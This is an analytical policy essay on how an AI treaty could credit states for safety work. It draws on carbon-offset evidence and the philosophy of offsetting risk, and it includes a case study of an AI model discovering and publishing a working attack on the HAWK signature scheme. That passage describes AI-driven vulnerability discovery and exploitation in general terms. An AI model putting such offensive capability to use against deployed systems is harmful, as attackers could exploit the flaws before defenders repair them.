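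**Cyber defence** often relies on finding flaws before attackers do, but attackers can use the same tools. Suppose attackers would find 20 serious flaws in widely used software on their own, and a state then releases a tool that finds those 20 and 80 more. The release helps if defenders repair 90 of the 100 in time, because attackers then have 10 left to exploit. It does harm if defenders repair only 70, which leaves 30. The state could make a benefit more likely by giving defenders the tool, or just the repairs, before anyone else. Repair speed is a real constraint. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that language models now discover so many bugs that people struggle to assess, verify and fix them all.

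**Biological defence** includes disease surveillance, vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These measures work whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or caused by someone who used AI to design a pathogen. Some defensive work is much easier to misuse than the rest. Better ventilation is almost useless to an attacker, but research into which mutations help a virus spread could help people start an epidemic as well as design vaccines. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses can also leak them, as Klotz and Sylvester's calculations illustrated. A credit for biological defence should therefore favour measures that protect people without producing new knowledge about how to cause harm.

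Safeguards inside an AI model belong in a different part of the accounts. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. These blocks protect people everywhere, but the host state's gross hazard already reflects them because they are safeguards on the company's own models.

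**Wider resilience** means keeping essential services running when something goes wrong. Hospitals can keep paper procedures, power companies can keep manual controls, and governments can store food and medicine. Unlike tools that find software flaws, these measures give attackers little help. But most of the benefit stays in the country that pays for them, so a state would earn credit mainly for helping other countries prepare or for protecting services they depend on, such as international payments.

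### HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes are mathematical methods for proving that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes in use today. It had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition to choose new standards, and nobody had yet deployed it.

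HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in a lattice, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry and turned it into an attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One Anthropic researcher, who was not an expert in this area, gave occasional guidance.

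The attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published working code for the attack on this version, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the code takes about three hours and 42 minutes to run on a server with 96 processor cores. Larger versions remain impractical to break. Designers could restore the intended security by doubling the key size, but that would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

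The first two steps of the evaluation chain worked here, since the scheme was weak and the model detected the weakness. Anthropic then told the people who could act on the result while there was still time to change or reject the scheme. It informed HAWK's designers in June and announced the attack publicly in July, including on NIST's mailing list.

Any resulting reduction in catastrophic risk was probably very small. NIST might not have chosen HAWK, other researchers might have found the weakness first, and attackers might never have caused a catastrophe with it. Suppose that, without Mythos Preview, there was a 20% chance that HAWK would be widely adopted, a 30% chance that attackers would then find and exploit the flaw before defenders replaced the scheme, and a 1% chance that such an attack would cause a catastrophe. If the discovery prevented adoption, it removed a 0.06% risk of catastrophe,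 spread over many years. Reviewing many schemes could reduce risk much more, and Anthropic has begun to examine others.

It is also unclear whether the United States should receive the credit as Anthropic's host. A private company paid for the discovery, and whether a state can claim credit for its firms' work is a separate question. The American government has a better claim through NIST, whose public competition invited people to look for such flaws before anyone relied on the schemes. Other countries contributed too. HAWK's international team included researchers from Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The team made the review possible by publishing the design.

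The same capability can also be used to attack. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company pointed it at. If banks or government networks had already relied on HAWK, a hostile user of an equally capable model could have kept the discovery secret. An attacker may also need to check less than a defender. Anthropic's researchers could confirm the HAWK attack by running it, but they needed nearly a month to become confident in a more theoretical attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. A criminal can use a working attack without fully understanding it, while defenders must still design and install a replacement.

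A fair account would credit the discovery of a flaw before anyone relied on the scheme, and count the model's ability to attack as part of the host state's gross hazard. It would also consider what the publication spread abroad. Anthropic and academic partners released a benchmark of how well models break ciphers, which helps defenders track the danger but could also help developers build models that break ciphers better.

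### Defence that only a frontier model can supply

The flaw in HAWK, which human experts missed in two years of examining the scheme, supports an argument for giving more generous credits to states with frontier developers. Anthropic warns that many ciphers protecting today's systems have received too little scrutiny and may contain weaknesses that models will soon be able to find. If criminals or hostile states are about to obtain such models, defenders need to find the weaknesses first, and only a state near the frontier can give them the means to do so. A treaty that restricted frontier development without crediting this work might leave every country more exposed to attack.

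This is a good argument for using frontier models defensively, but a weaker one for building the next model. Suppose the next model's defensive work would lower other countries' hazard by 0.20 points, while an existing model could lower it by 0.15 if the state used it as intensively. The new model then adds only 0.05 points. If building and using it raises the state's gross hazard by 0.10, the world is 0.05 points less safe. Under a treaty that credited the new model with the full 0.20, this would count as an improvement of 0.10.

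The leading state may also be partly responsible for the capabilities of the attackers it wants to defend against. If capabilities spread from leader to follower as they do in Gan's model, building a stronger AI system to protect other countries also means their enemies get one sooner.

The case for a credit is stronger if a rival would build an equally capable model anyway, and if existing models cannot find the flaws that the rival's model would exploit. The defending state would then gain time to fix those flaws, and the fixes would keep working after the rival caught up. But the state would have to show that defenders could finish the fixes during its lead, since finding a flaw gives no protection until it is fixed.

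## Measuring a contribution and proving it was additional

A treaty that grants credits needs a unit for them. The unit could be based on a state's inputs, such as money, staff and computing power, or on its outputs, such as tools, tests and software repairs. It could also be based on an estimate of how much risk a contribution removes. Credits should reflect that reduction in risk, but an estimate of it is much harder to check than a budget or a list of publications.

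### Inputs, outputs and estimates of risk

Inputs leave records that auditors can inspect, and people in the field already set targets for them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to put 20% of the computing power it had secured by then into superintelligence alignment over four years. Gan also cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

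Auditors can measure a laboratory's computing power more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research, since much of the work is both. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes that American developers spend a minimum share of their computing power, eventually perhaps 25%, on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start at about 5%, a share small enough to tolerate even if companies misused all of it. It expects that companies may keep their best production code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to real systems.

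Publication would be a weaker safeguard in a treaty. It removes a company's reason to disguise capability research as safety work, but any that was still published under that label would reach developers in every country and increase the risk there.

Inspectors might be able to check safety research while they check other things. Gan models two countries that pause frontier development for 36 months and commit to matching each other's safety research. In the model, matching lowers the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 2.3% to 1.6% and keeps the agreement worthwhile for both sides until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The gain disappears if the extra checks raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

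Even a perfect audit of inputs would reveal little about risk. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory that quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to safety learns only 1.5 times as fast, so a credit proportional to computing power would grow much faster than the knowledge it rewards. Research productivity matters even more. At the productivity that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, leaving about 6% of it after a year. At half that productivity, 24% would remain, although an auditor would record the same input.

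Outputs are closer to what a treaty is meant to achieve, because a tool has to exist and a repair has to work, and independent testers can confirm both. But a state credited for each item could split one finding into five papers or repair a thousand trivial bugs, and AI agents now make such work easy. A count would also give the flaw in HAWK the same weight as any other bug. And a good tool may go unused. Safety research reduces risk only when governments and AI companies adopt its recommendations, according to a landscape analysis that Rethink Priorities commissioned. Counting the foreign developers who run a tool before each release would therefore be better than counting tools.

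To estimate risk directly, the AI Futures Project would give several outside assessors the same access as a company's employees and take a weighted average of their estimates. It expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates and doubts that an institution can easily resist this pressure. A state seeking credit would have reason to press for a low estimate of the hazard it creates and a high estimate of the hazard its tool reduces abroad.

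Private insurers have more practice at pricing risk, but they struggle with AI too. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point to the opacity of many AI systems and to shared components that could make failures spread across industries. Insurers can at least correct their prices as claims come in, but there are no claims to learn from when a catastrophe has never happened.

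| Unit | What inspectors can check | How a state could game it | Distance from risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Budgets, staff, computing power | Relabel capability research as safety | Far: the same spending may achieve a lot or nothing |
| Outputs | Whether a tool works and who runs it | Split results, fix trivial flaws | Closer, if developers abroad use the output |
| Estimated risk reduction | The assessors' methods and access | Press or select the assessors | The right quantity, but with very large errors |

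Inputs and outputs are more useful for rejecting claims than for setting the size of a credit. If a state has spent nothing, or no foreign developer uses its tool, assessors can refuse the claim without estimating probabilities.

### Putting a price on an offset

The few attempts to calculate the cost of offsetting AI risk concern individuals and companies. An informal model from 2025 estimates how much a person would need to donate to AI safety charities to cancel the harm of paying for an AI subscription. It assumes that a dollar of revenue raises a company's valuation by several dollars, that the company raises and spends 5% to 20% of the increase, and that frontier companies together spend $66 billion in 2026. It estimates that cancelling the harm of all that spending would take between $0.3 billion and $10 billion, which is 10 to 100 times the $30 million to $100 million a year it attributes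 to the AI safety community.

The answer varies widely within these ranges. If a dollar of revenue adds $7 to the valuation, the company spends 10% of that, and the total offset costs $3 billion, the subscriber owes about 3 cents per dollar. If the dollar adds $36, the company spends 20%, and the total offset costs $10 billion, the subscriber owes $1.09. The model's mean across all the combinations is $0.87 in donations per dollar of subscription, but its median is $0.06.

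The gap arises because the estimate is skewed. The cost cannot fall below zero, but there is a small chance that it is very high. To take a simpler case, if there is a 90% chance that an offset costs $0.05 and a 10% chance that it costs $8, the median is $0.05 and the mean is about $0.85. When many uncertain factors multiply, the result often follows a lognormal distribution, for which

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

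where σ measures the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. A mean 14.5 times the median implies that σ is about 2.3, so an error of a factor of ten in either direction would be quite ordinary. Someone who paid the median would cover the harm half the time, and someone who paid the mean would cover it about 88% of the time.

At the mean rate, a state whose companies earned $100 million from AI subscriptions would owe $87 million in safety work, but it would owe only $6 million at the median rate. Negotiators who agreed on all the evidence could still disagree about which rate to use.

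The mean is the better choice if a treaty is meant to avoid raising risk on average, but the result depends on which quantity the assessors average. Suppose they are certain that a dollar of frontier spending adds one unit of hazard, and think a dollar of safety spending removes either 1 unit or 100, with equal probability. Offsetting a dollar of frontier spending would then cost either $1 or $0.01, or about $0.50 on average. But a safety dollar removes 50.5 units on average, so paying only $0.02 would leave the expected hazard unchanged. There would also be a 50% chance that this payment cancelled just 2% of the added hazard. Assessors should therefore estimate the hazard added and the hazard removed separately, and the treaty should set how sure they must be that the reduction covers the increase.

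A cruder calculation is based on the assumption that each $10 million removes 1% of the risk from AI, so $1 billion would remove all of it. Dividing $1 billion by 20,000 AI researchers gives $50,000 each, enough to fund roughly one safety researcher for every two people working on capability. The ratio is easy to remember and audit, but it depends on the hundredth $10 million achieving as much as the first.

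### Asking experts and matching funds

A treaty that relied on expert estimates would need to give the experts a reason to be honest. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a way to do this for a national scheme in which the government insures developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Developers of large models would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the risk, as estimated in regular surveys of independent experts and the developers.

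The surveys would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each participant answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method then rewards answers that are more common than the participants predicted. In its basic form, the score for an answer is

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If 30% of experts say that a type of training run carries a high risk, and the group had predicted that 15% would, that answer scores ln 2, or 0.69. The 70% who say the risk is low score ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will think that view is more common than other experts predict, and so will expect that answer to score well.

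Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, making sure that most participants are independent, and fining collusion. A treaty could likewise exclude the answers of experts from the state that claims a credit. Collusion between two allied governments that endorsed each other's claims would be harder to deter, since no international body could easily fine them. The method also rewards sincere belief rather than accuracy, so if most experts share a mistake about AI risk, their honest answers will repeat it.

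Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in 2019. Developers give money to the projects they find useful, and the government tops up each project's funds to

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts. If three developers give $1 million each, F is (1 + 1 + 1)², or $9 million, so the government adds $6 million. If one developer gives $3 million and nobody else gives anything, F is $3 million and the government adds nothing. The formula favours projects that several developers want, which are also the ones they are most likely to adopt.

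The lone developer could cheat by routing $1 million through each of two partners and collecting the $6 million. Honest developers may also favour research that improves their products, so safety remains entangled with capability. Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing.

### Tests for a valid credit

Carbon markets have dealt with the problem of crediting reductions for much longer. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, use a formula that separates the main questions:

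offset achievement ratio = A × (B − P − L) ÷ C

B is the baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without the project, and P is what the project emitted. L is leakage, the emissions the project caused elsewhere. A is additionality, which ranges from 0 if the project would have gone ahead without the money from credits to 1 if it depended on that money. C is the number of credits issued.

The same arithmetic works for AI. State A's safety tool lowers the combined hazard of B and C from 1.5% a year to 1.05%, and A claims credit for 0.45 percentage points. Assessors find that developers in B and C were already working on a similar method, which would have lowered the hazard to 1.35% anyway, so the tool accounts for only 0.30 points of the reduction. Some developers disliked the tool's restrictions and moved to a fourth country, where the hazard rose by 0.05 points, leaving a net reduction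 of 0.25. The assessors also judge that there was only a 40% chance that A needed the credit to fund the work. The valid credit is therefore 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10 points, less than a quarter of the claim.

The last step is needed because a credit lets A create more hazard. If A would have published the tool anyway, the credit adds that hazard without adding any benefit. The step may still seem unfair, since the tool protects B and C whatever A's motives were.

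The formula leaves out two further tests. One is permanence, which means that a reduction lasts. A fire can release the carbon in a protected forest, so forestry projects set aside some credits as insurance. A reassessment of 57 such projects, cited by Probst and colleagues, found that they received on average 26.5% more credits than careful insurance would have allowed. Published safety knowledge remains available, but it can stop working on new models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* concludes that regulators need to measure both how much safety knowledge reduces hazard today and how well it carries over to stronger models.

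Double counting means using one reduction twice. In carbon markets, more than half of cookstove projects operate in areas where other projects sell credits for protecting the forest, so both may claim credit for the same unburned wood. For AI, double counting is most likely when a state claims credit for its own safeguards, which its gross hazard already reflects, or when several states claim credit for the same tool.

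### The record of carbon credits

The best evidence on how such tests work in practice comes from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which governments set up under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. It let firms in rich countries meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in poorer ones. A central board was supposed to approve only projects that would not have been profitable without the credits.

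*How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016) examined the mechanism's rules and how the main types of project had applied them. It concluded that 85% of the projects were unlikely to deliver reductions that were both additional and not overestimated, and that only 2% were highly likely to. The industry association IETA (2017) replied that the mechanism's benefits had "far outweighed its shortcomings" and that it had steadily improved. The mechanism may well have spread useful technology, but that would not cancel the emissions of a firm that had relied on a credit with no additional reduction behind it.

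Wind farms in India show how regulators can misjudge additionality. In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,000 of them, looking for farms that received credits under the Clean Development Mechanism but were more attractive investments than farms built without credits. By this test, at least 52% of the approved offsets went to farms that investors would very likely have built anyway. Polluters then bought these offsets and used them to emit more.

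Probst and colleagues reviewed the most rigorous evidence from the CDM and other programmes. Among almost 65,000 records, they found 14 studies, covering 2,346 projects, that compared the projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land or households outside the scheme. Less than 16% of the credits issued to these projects represented real emission reductions. Projects of these types account for about a fifth of all credits issued.

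| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% (no significant effect) |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% (no significant effect) |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destroying the industrial gas SF6 | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying the industrial gas HFC-23 | 68% |

Most of the studies behind these estimates covered only some of the ways a project can earn too many credits, and different methods give different results. Two research groups assessed the same 26 forest projects and found average ratios of 10.5% and 18.5%, and their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated. Both ratios are still far too low to justify the number of credits issued.

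The failures had several causes. In American forestry, many owners who joined had been cutting less timber than the regional average for decades, so they earned credits without changing anything. Cookstove developers relied on surveys in which people may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. Some chemical plants produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. At two Russian SF6 projects, the amount rose to as much as 85 times the usual estimate.

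Crediting can accompany a large rise in emissions. *Paying to pollute* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, VoxDev, 2025) compares Chinese manufacturers in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) with similar firms outside it. The participants had forecast that their emissions would fall by 20%, but their emissions rose by 49% over four years. The paper attributes 70% of the rise to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to take part, and 30% to firms using their more efficient equipment to expand production.

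### Which failures would carry over to AI

AI credits would have the same selection problem. The states most ready to claim them would be those that had already planned large safety programmes, just as the forest owners who joined had already planned to cut little. The states would also know far more than the assessors about what they would have done without a credit. Cames and colleagues consider this imbalance inherent to crediting.

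States would also be tempted to create a problem and then earn credit for solving it, as the chemical plants did with their extra gas. A state could let its companies release a model that is good at hacking, then claim credit for helping other countries repair the flaws the model finds.

Reductions in AI risk would be harder to measure than reductions in carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and researchers can compare hundreds of wind farms or measure how much wood a household burns. There are only a few frontier AI states, with no comparable group outside the treaty, and a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of whether the yearly risk was 1% or 0.5%. Probst and colleagues suggest that crediting programmes might exclude projects whose effects assessors cannot separate from outside influences. That rule would exclude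 much AI safety work, because the hazard changes with each new generation of models for many reasons besides the safety work.

But the task would be easier in some ways for an AI treaty. There might be only a few dozen claims a year, few enough to examine each one closely, whereas the CDM had to judge more than 3,000 projects. The other parties to the treaty would also have a reason to challenge weak claims, because they would bear the extra danger from an inflated credit. In a carbon market, the buyer and the seller may both gain from one.

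The high ratio for HFC-23 suggests which contributions are the best candidates for credit. Plants have no commercial reason to destroy this gas unless a regulator demands it or somebody pays, so the projects were probably additional, even though some plants inflated the amounts. A wind farm earns most of its money from electricity, and credits rarely decide whether investors build it. An AI training method that also makes a product more popular resembles the wind farm. Free software for verifying a treaty, or years of maintenance for a tool that only foreign developers use, is more like destroying the gas. A treaty could restrict credits to work that has little commercial value to whoever does it, as some carbon programmes now exclude wind power in most countries.

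### Who should receive the credit

Much frontier safety work comes from companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a steady flow of company research and frameworks on the safety of models, computing infrastructure and applications. A single project may involve a grant from one government, a laboratory in a second country and users in a third. If the project lowers the hazard by 0.30 points and all three states claim the full reduction, the total recorded under the treaty will be 0.90 points.

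Crediting the **funder** rewards the state that decided to support the work, and grants are easy to trace. Assessors can also judge additionality by asking whether the work would have happened without the money. The main weakness is that governments would have an incentive to claim credit by funding projects that companies or charities were about to pay for.

Crediting the **host state**, where the company has its laboratory or headquarters, would cover work that no government funded, but the state may have done nothing to cause that work. It would also reward countries for having a large AI industry, which is the source of their gross hazard. Companies could shift the credit by moving a safety team abroad. A host should receive credit only for work that it caused, for example through a law requiring companies to publish safety research. Under this rule, the United States would get no credit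 for Anthropic's decision to examine HAWK.

The **adopter** takes the step that finally reduces the risk, and may end up with slower or more expensive systems. It is already rewarded in the accounts because its own gross hazard falls, so a separate credit would count the same reduction twice.

When two states both caused a result, a treaty could divide the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. For example, suppose a funder working with one state's public laboratory achieves a reduction of 0.30 points. With another laboratory the funder would have achieved 0.20, and without the funder the first laboratory would have achieved nothing. The funder adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, for an average of 0.25. The laboratory adds nothing if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes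 second, for an average of 0.05. The shares sum to 0.30, so nothing is counted twice. But each share depends on guesses about what would have happened without the other participant, and the number of guesses grows quickly as more states join.

### Paying after results

Cames and colleagues recommend moving from offsets to results-based finance, in which a donor pays for verified reductions but cannot count them against its own emissions. An AI treaty could do something similar with a common fund. For example, the fund could promise a state $100 million for a safety tool. It would pay $25 million once independent testers confirmed that the tool worked on current models, and another $25 million after each of the next three years if developers with at least half of the frontier computing power abroad still used it. If new models made the tool useless after the first year, the state would receive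 $50 million.

This would deal well with adoption that never happens and tools that stop working. It would also make it less dangerous for assessors to overestimate a contribution, because a mistaken payment only wastes money, whereas a mistaken credit allows a state to create extra hazard.

Paying states only after they deliver results would not prove that their work was additional, since the fund could still pay for work that a state had already planned. The fund's goal is a lower chance of catastrophe, which it could not observe. It would have to pay for signs of progress such as adoption and test scores, and states would learn to produce those signs. Poorer countries and small research groups might also be unable to wait years for their money, so the fund would need to pay some of them in advance and accept that some projects would fail.

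## Whether reducing one risk can excuse imposing another

Even if assessors could measure a state's contribution exactly and show that it was additional, it might not entitle the state to create new danger in return. Most of the philosophers who have studied this moral question were thinking about people who fly and then pay for carbon offsets. John Broome argued in 2012 that someone who offsets all their emissions does no harm by emitting, a view that *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) describes as widely endorsed. Credits for states depend on much the same idea.

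### Three boat trips

Barry and Cullity's account bears most directly on credits. They first published it in the journal *Ethics* in 2022, using the example of people who go boating upstream of a town, and they defend it in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* Berkey restates the cases with round numbers in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* Each boat trip releases 100 units of a toxin, which on average causes one extra cancer death downstream.

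In the simplest case, the boater also runs a machine that extracts 100 units of the toxin from the river. The town then faces the same risk as if the boater had stayed at home. Barry and Cullity's "standard baseline" is the harm people could expect if the boater had neither gone boating nor run the machine.

Now suppose the townspeople had already hired the boater to extract 100 units. The boater does so, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. The river is no worse than before, but the town has not received the cleaner river it paid for. The moralized baseline therefore includes any risk reduction the boater already owed but excludes the boater's other actions.

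In the last case, the boater's neighbour Ned plans a boating trip. The boater pays Ned to stay ashore and then goes boating instead. The town is no worse off than if Ned had gone, yet Barry and Cullity judge that the boater has wrongly imposed a risk. Their attributional baseline leaves out both the boater's actions and the risk that Ned would have imposed. If the river starts with 1,000 units of toxin, the three cases compare as follows.

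| What the boater does | Toxin afterwards | Baseline that decides the case | Toxin at that baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes boating and extracts 100 units | 1,000 | Standard | 1,000 | 0 |
| Does the same after the town has paid for the extraction | 1,000 | Moralized | 900 | 100 |
| Pays Ned to stay ashore and goes boating | 1,100 | Attributional | 1,000 | 100 |

The boater must not impose excessive risk relative to any of these baselines, or to a fourth that combines them. If the boater meets this condition, the risk does not make their conduct wrong, but something else about it might.

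Barry and Cullity call the extraction "sequestering" and the payment to Ned "forestalling". Carbon offsets can do either. Planting trees removes carbon dioxide from the air, while giving people cleaner stoves prevents some of their emissions. On this account, only sequestering can make up for the donor's own emissions.

### Berkey's objection

Berkey agrees that paying Ned does not excuse boating if extractors do not exist. It is then wrong for anyone to go boating, and the boater would be using Ned's wrongful plan to justify doing the same thing. But suppose the boater could either extract the toxin for $100 or pay Ned $100 to stay ashore. The boater then has an acceptable way to go boating and gains nothing from Ned's bad intentions. Berkey thinks paying Ned may still be wrong here, but much less seriously. The attributional baseline treats the two cases as equally wrong.

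If Ned would accept $50, paying him looks worse again, since the boater saves $50 only because Ned is willing to do wrong. Berkey then adds a mixed option, in which the boater pays Ned $50 and spends the other $50 on extracting 50 units, leaving 1,050 units in the river. If the boater instead spends the whole $100 on extraction, Ned goes boating too and the river ends up with 1,100. Both options cost the boater the same, and the people downstream would prefer the mixed one. Yet Barry and Cullity's account forbids it, because 1,050 is more than the attributional baseline of 1,000, and permits full extraction, which leaves more toxin in the water.

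Berkey instead proposes that the boater must spend at least what it would cost to extract all the toxin from the trip, and must use the money in whatever way reduces the total risk most.

Barry and Cullity partly anticipate this objection. According to Berkey, they discuss a case in which stopping someone else reduces the overall risk, and they hold that this does not justify the boater's own risk. A defender could add that the boater is responsible for their own toxin, not for the river's overall condition. That position is consistent but hard to defend to the people downstream, who would have to accept more toxin because of a rule meant to protect them.

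### Who bears the risk

An offset may also protect different people from those the original activity endangers. Barry and Cullity compare three boaters. Meg's motor boat releases a toxin into a river, and she extracts as much as it releases. Peg rows, so she releases none. Greg does the same as Meg but extracts the toxin from another river, which makes one town safer and another less safe. The benefit to one town doesn't obviously justify the risk to the other.

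Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, objects that carbon offsetting resembles Greg's conduct, because the people an emission harms are probably not the people the offset helps, so the emitter still owes the victims something. Barry and Cullity reply that this confuses harm with risk. Suppose someone will draw lots from a bag to decide who suffers some harm, and you shake the bag before the draw. You have probably changed who will suffer, but you haven't made anyone more likely to suffer. In their view, emitting and fully offsetting is like shaking the bag, because nobody can tell in advance who will gain and who will lose.

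In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson agree with Stefánsson's conclusion. They distinguish four kinds of offset, using an example in which Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot.

- He catches the brick before it lands, which prevents the harm.
- The brick breaks a bone, and he pays her hospital bills, which compensates her.
- He instead gives money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet. This prevents similar injuries to other people.
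- He gives the money to UNICEF, which helps other people in other ways.

They argue that, on most moral theories, only catching the brick makes it permissible to drop it. Carbon offsetting looks like catching the brick, but they class it with the gift to the bricklayers' charity. Because the weather is so chaotic, adding carbon dioxide in one place and removing it in another changes when and where storms and droughts occur for decades, so some people suffer who would otherwise have been safe.

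They compare this with a man called Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety in poor countries, preventing at least as many deaths. Nobody would excuse him. They answer the point about risk with the case of a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians, then throws the crowd a bulletproof vest. Each civilian's chance of death is no higher than before, but the mercenary has still acted terribly.

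The mercenary case is a problem for any theory on which only risk matters. It is less of a problem for Barry and Cullity, who were writing about recklessness and negligence and do not claim that an action is acceptable whenever it adds no risk. Unlike the mercenary, a state that develops a dangerous AI system usually is not trying to kill people, so its case is closer to Meg's, provided it endangers the same people it protects.

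### Where offsetting would have to stop

John and colleagues also have a general argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's view of the mercenary. They show that five plausible principles about offsets of Marvin's kind, which help people other than the victims, cannot all be true:

1. Someone can make at least one wrong action permissible with an offset of this kind.
2. No offset could make some actions permissible, such as Marvin's arson.
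3. If an offset can excuse one wrong, then some offset, perhaps a larger one, can excuse a wrong that is only negligibly worse.
4. If one wrong is at least as serious as a second, and the second at least as serious as a third, then the first is at least as serious as the third.
5. There are no large gaps in seriousness between possible wrongs.

If an offset can excuse a minor wrong, then by the third principle an offset can also excuse one that is very slightly worse. Because there are no large gaps in severity between wrongs, enough of these steps lead to arson or murder, which the second principle says no offset can excuse. Anyone who accepts offsetting must therefore either allow people to offset any wrong or draw a sharp line between two almost identical actions. John and colleagues prefer to give up the first principle. They still think that someone who has taken a flight may have a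 duty to donate afterwards, but the donation does not make the flight permissible.

This dilemma fits AI risk closely because the risk can rise in arbitrarily small steps. If a state may offset an extra 0.01% annual chance of catastrophe, it is hard to say why it may not offset 0.02%, and so on up to 10%.

A treaty could soften the dilemma by making larger hazards progressively more expensive to offset. Suppose that a state adding a hazard of h must reduce risk elsewhere by

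h ÷ (1 − h/H)

where H is a limit that no state may reach. If H is 1 percentage point, adding 0.1 points requires a reduction of 0.11, adding 0.5 requires 1.0, and adding 0.9 requires 9.0. If the other states' hazards come to only 1.5 points, the most that anyone could offset is 0.6, even by eliminating all of them. The cost rises smoothly instead of jumping at an arbitrary point. Someone still has to choose H, and a state just below the limit still differs very little from one just above it. But the parties to a treaty can live with that, just as drivers live with speed limits, because a rule can be useful without marking an exact moral boundary.

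### From boats to states

None of these philosophers discusses AI treaties, so applying their distinctions to states extends their work, and the parallels are open to dispute. In the earlier example, state A has already adopted its own safety tool. Sharing it lowers the combined hazard of B and C by 0.45 points, and A uses a credit of that size for new development. The global sum is 2.9% whether A does both or neither, so A adds no risk relative to the standard baseline.

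The attributional baseline leaves out the 0.45 points of hazard that the tool prevents B and C from creating, so it is 2.45%. A exceeds it by exactly the hazard that its new development adds. On Barry and Cullity's account, A therefore cannot use the tool to justify new development. The same applies to most of the safety contributions in this debate, because they reduce hazards that other states create.

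| What state A does | Closest case on the river | Could it offset new hazard, on Barry and Cullity's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds safeguards to its own models | Using a cleaner boat | No further credit, since gross hazard already reflects them |
| Repairs old flaws in software that people use everywhere | Extracting toxin already in the river | Perhaps, if A did not already owe the repairs |
| Makes B's future models safer | Paying for a filter on Ned's boat | No |
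| Gives help that the treaty already requires | Extracting toxin after the town has paid for it | No |

The analogy is imperfect for the software repairs, because an attacker must still decide to exploit a flaw, whereas toxin in a river does harm without anyone's decision. The comparison between B and Ned is also questionable, because Ned's trip would have been wrong, but B may be developing AI within its treaty limits. If so, A is not taking advantage of anyone's wrongdoing, and Berkey's reason for refusing a credit is weaker. The attributional baseline applies whether or not B is acting wrongly.

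Berkey's rule would allow some credits but make them more expensive. Suppose A could remove 0.45 points of its own new hazard with stronger safeguards costing $600 million, or reduce the hazards of B and C by the same amount for $300 million. A would have to spend at least $600 million even if it chose to reduce the foreign hazards. If it spent all of this abroad and the second $300 million achieved as much as the first, it would reduce those hazards by 0.90 points, twice what it added. But if no safeguard could remove the new hazard at any price, A would be like the boater in a world without extractors, and the rule would not permit the development. This may be true of the most capable systems, because developers cannot yet guarantee how they will behave.

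Low prices would not excuse A either. Berkey argues that carbon offsets are cheap largely because so few people buy them, which leaves the cheapest ways of reducing emissions still available. On this view, a conscientious emitter should pay what an offset would cost if everyone who ought to buy one did. AI safety may be cheap for a similar reason. If most states neglect it, the first to invest can make the easiest improvements, and a credit based on their low cost would let that state benefit from the others' neglect.

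A's existing obligations depend on more than the text of the treaty. A country whose research helped B build dangerous systems arguably has a duty to help make them safe. If A's exports of knowledge raised B's hazard by 0.20 points and A's tool then reduces it by 0.30, only 0.10 points of that reduction go beyond repairing the damage.

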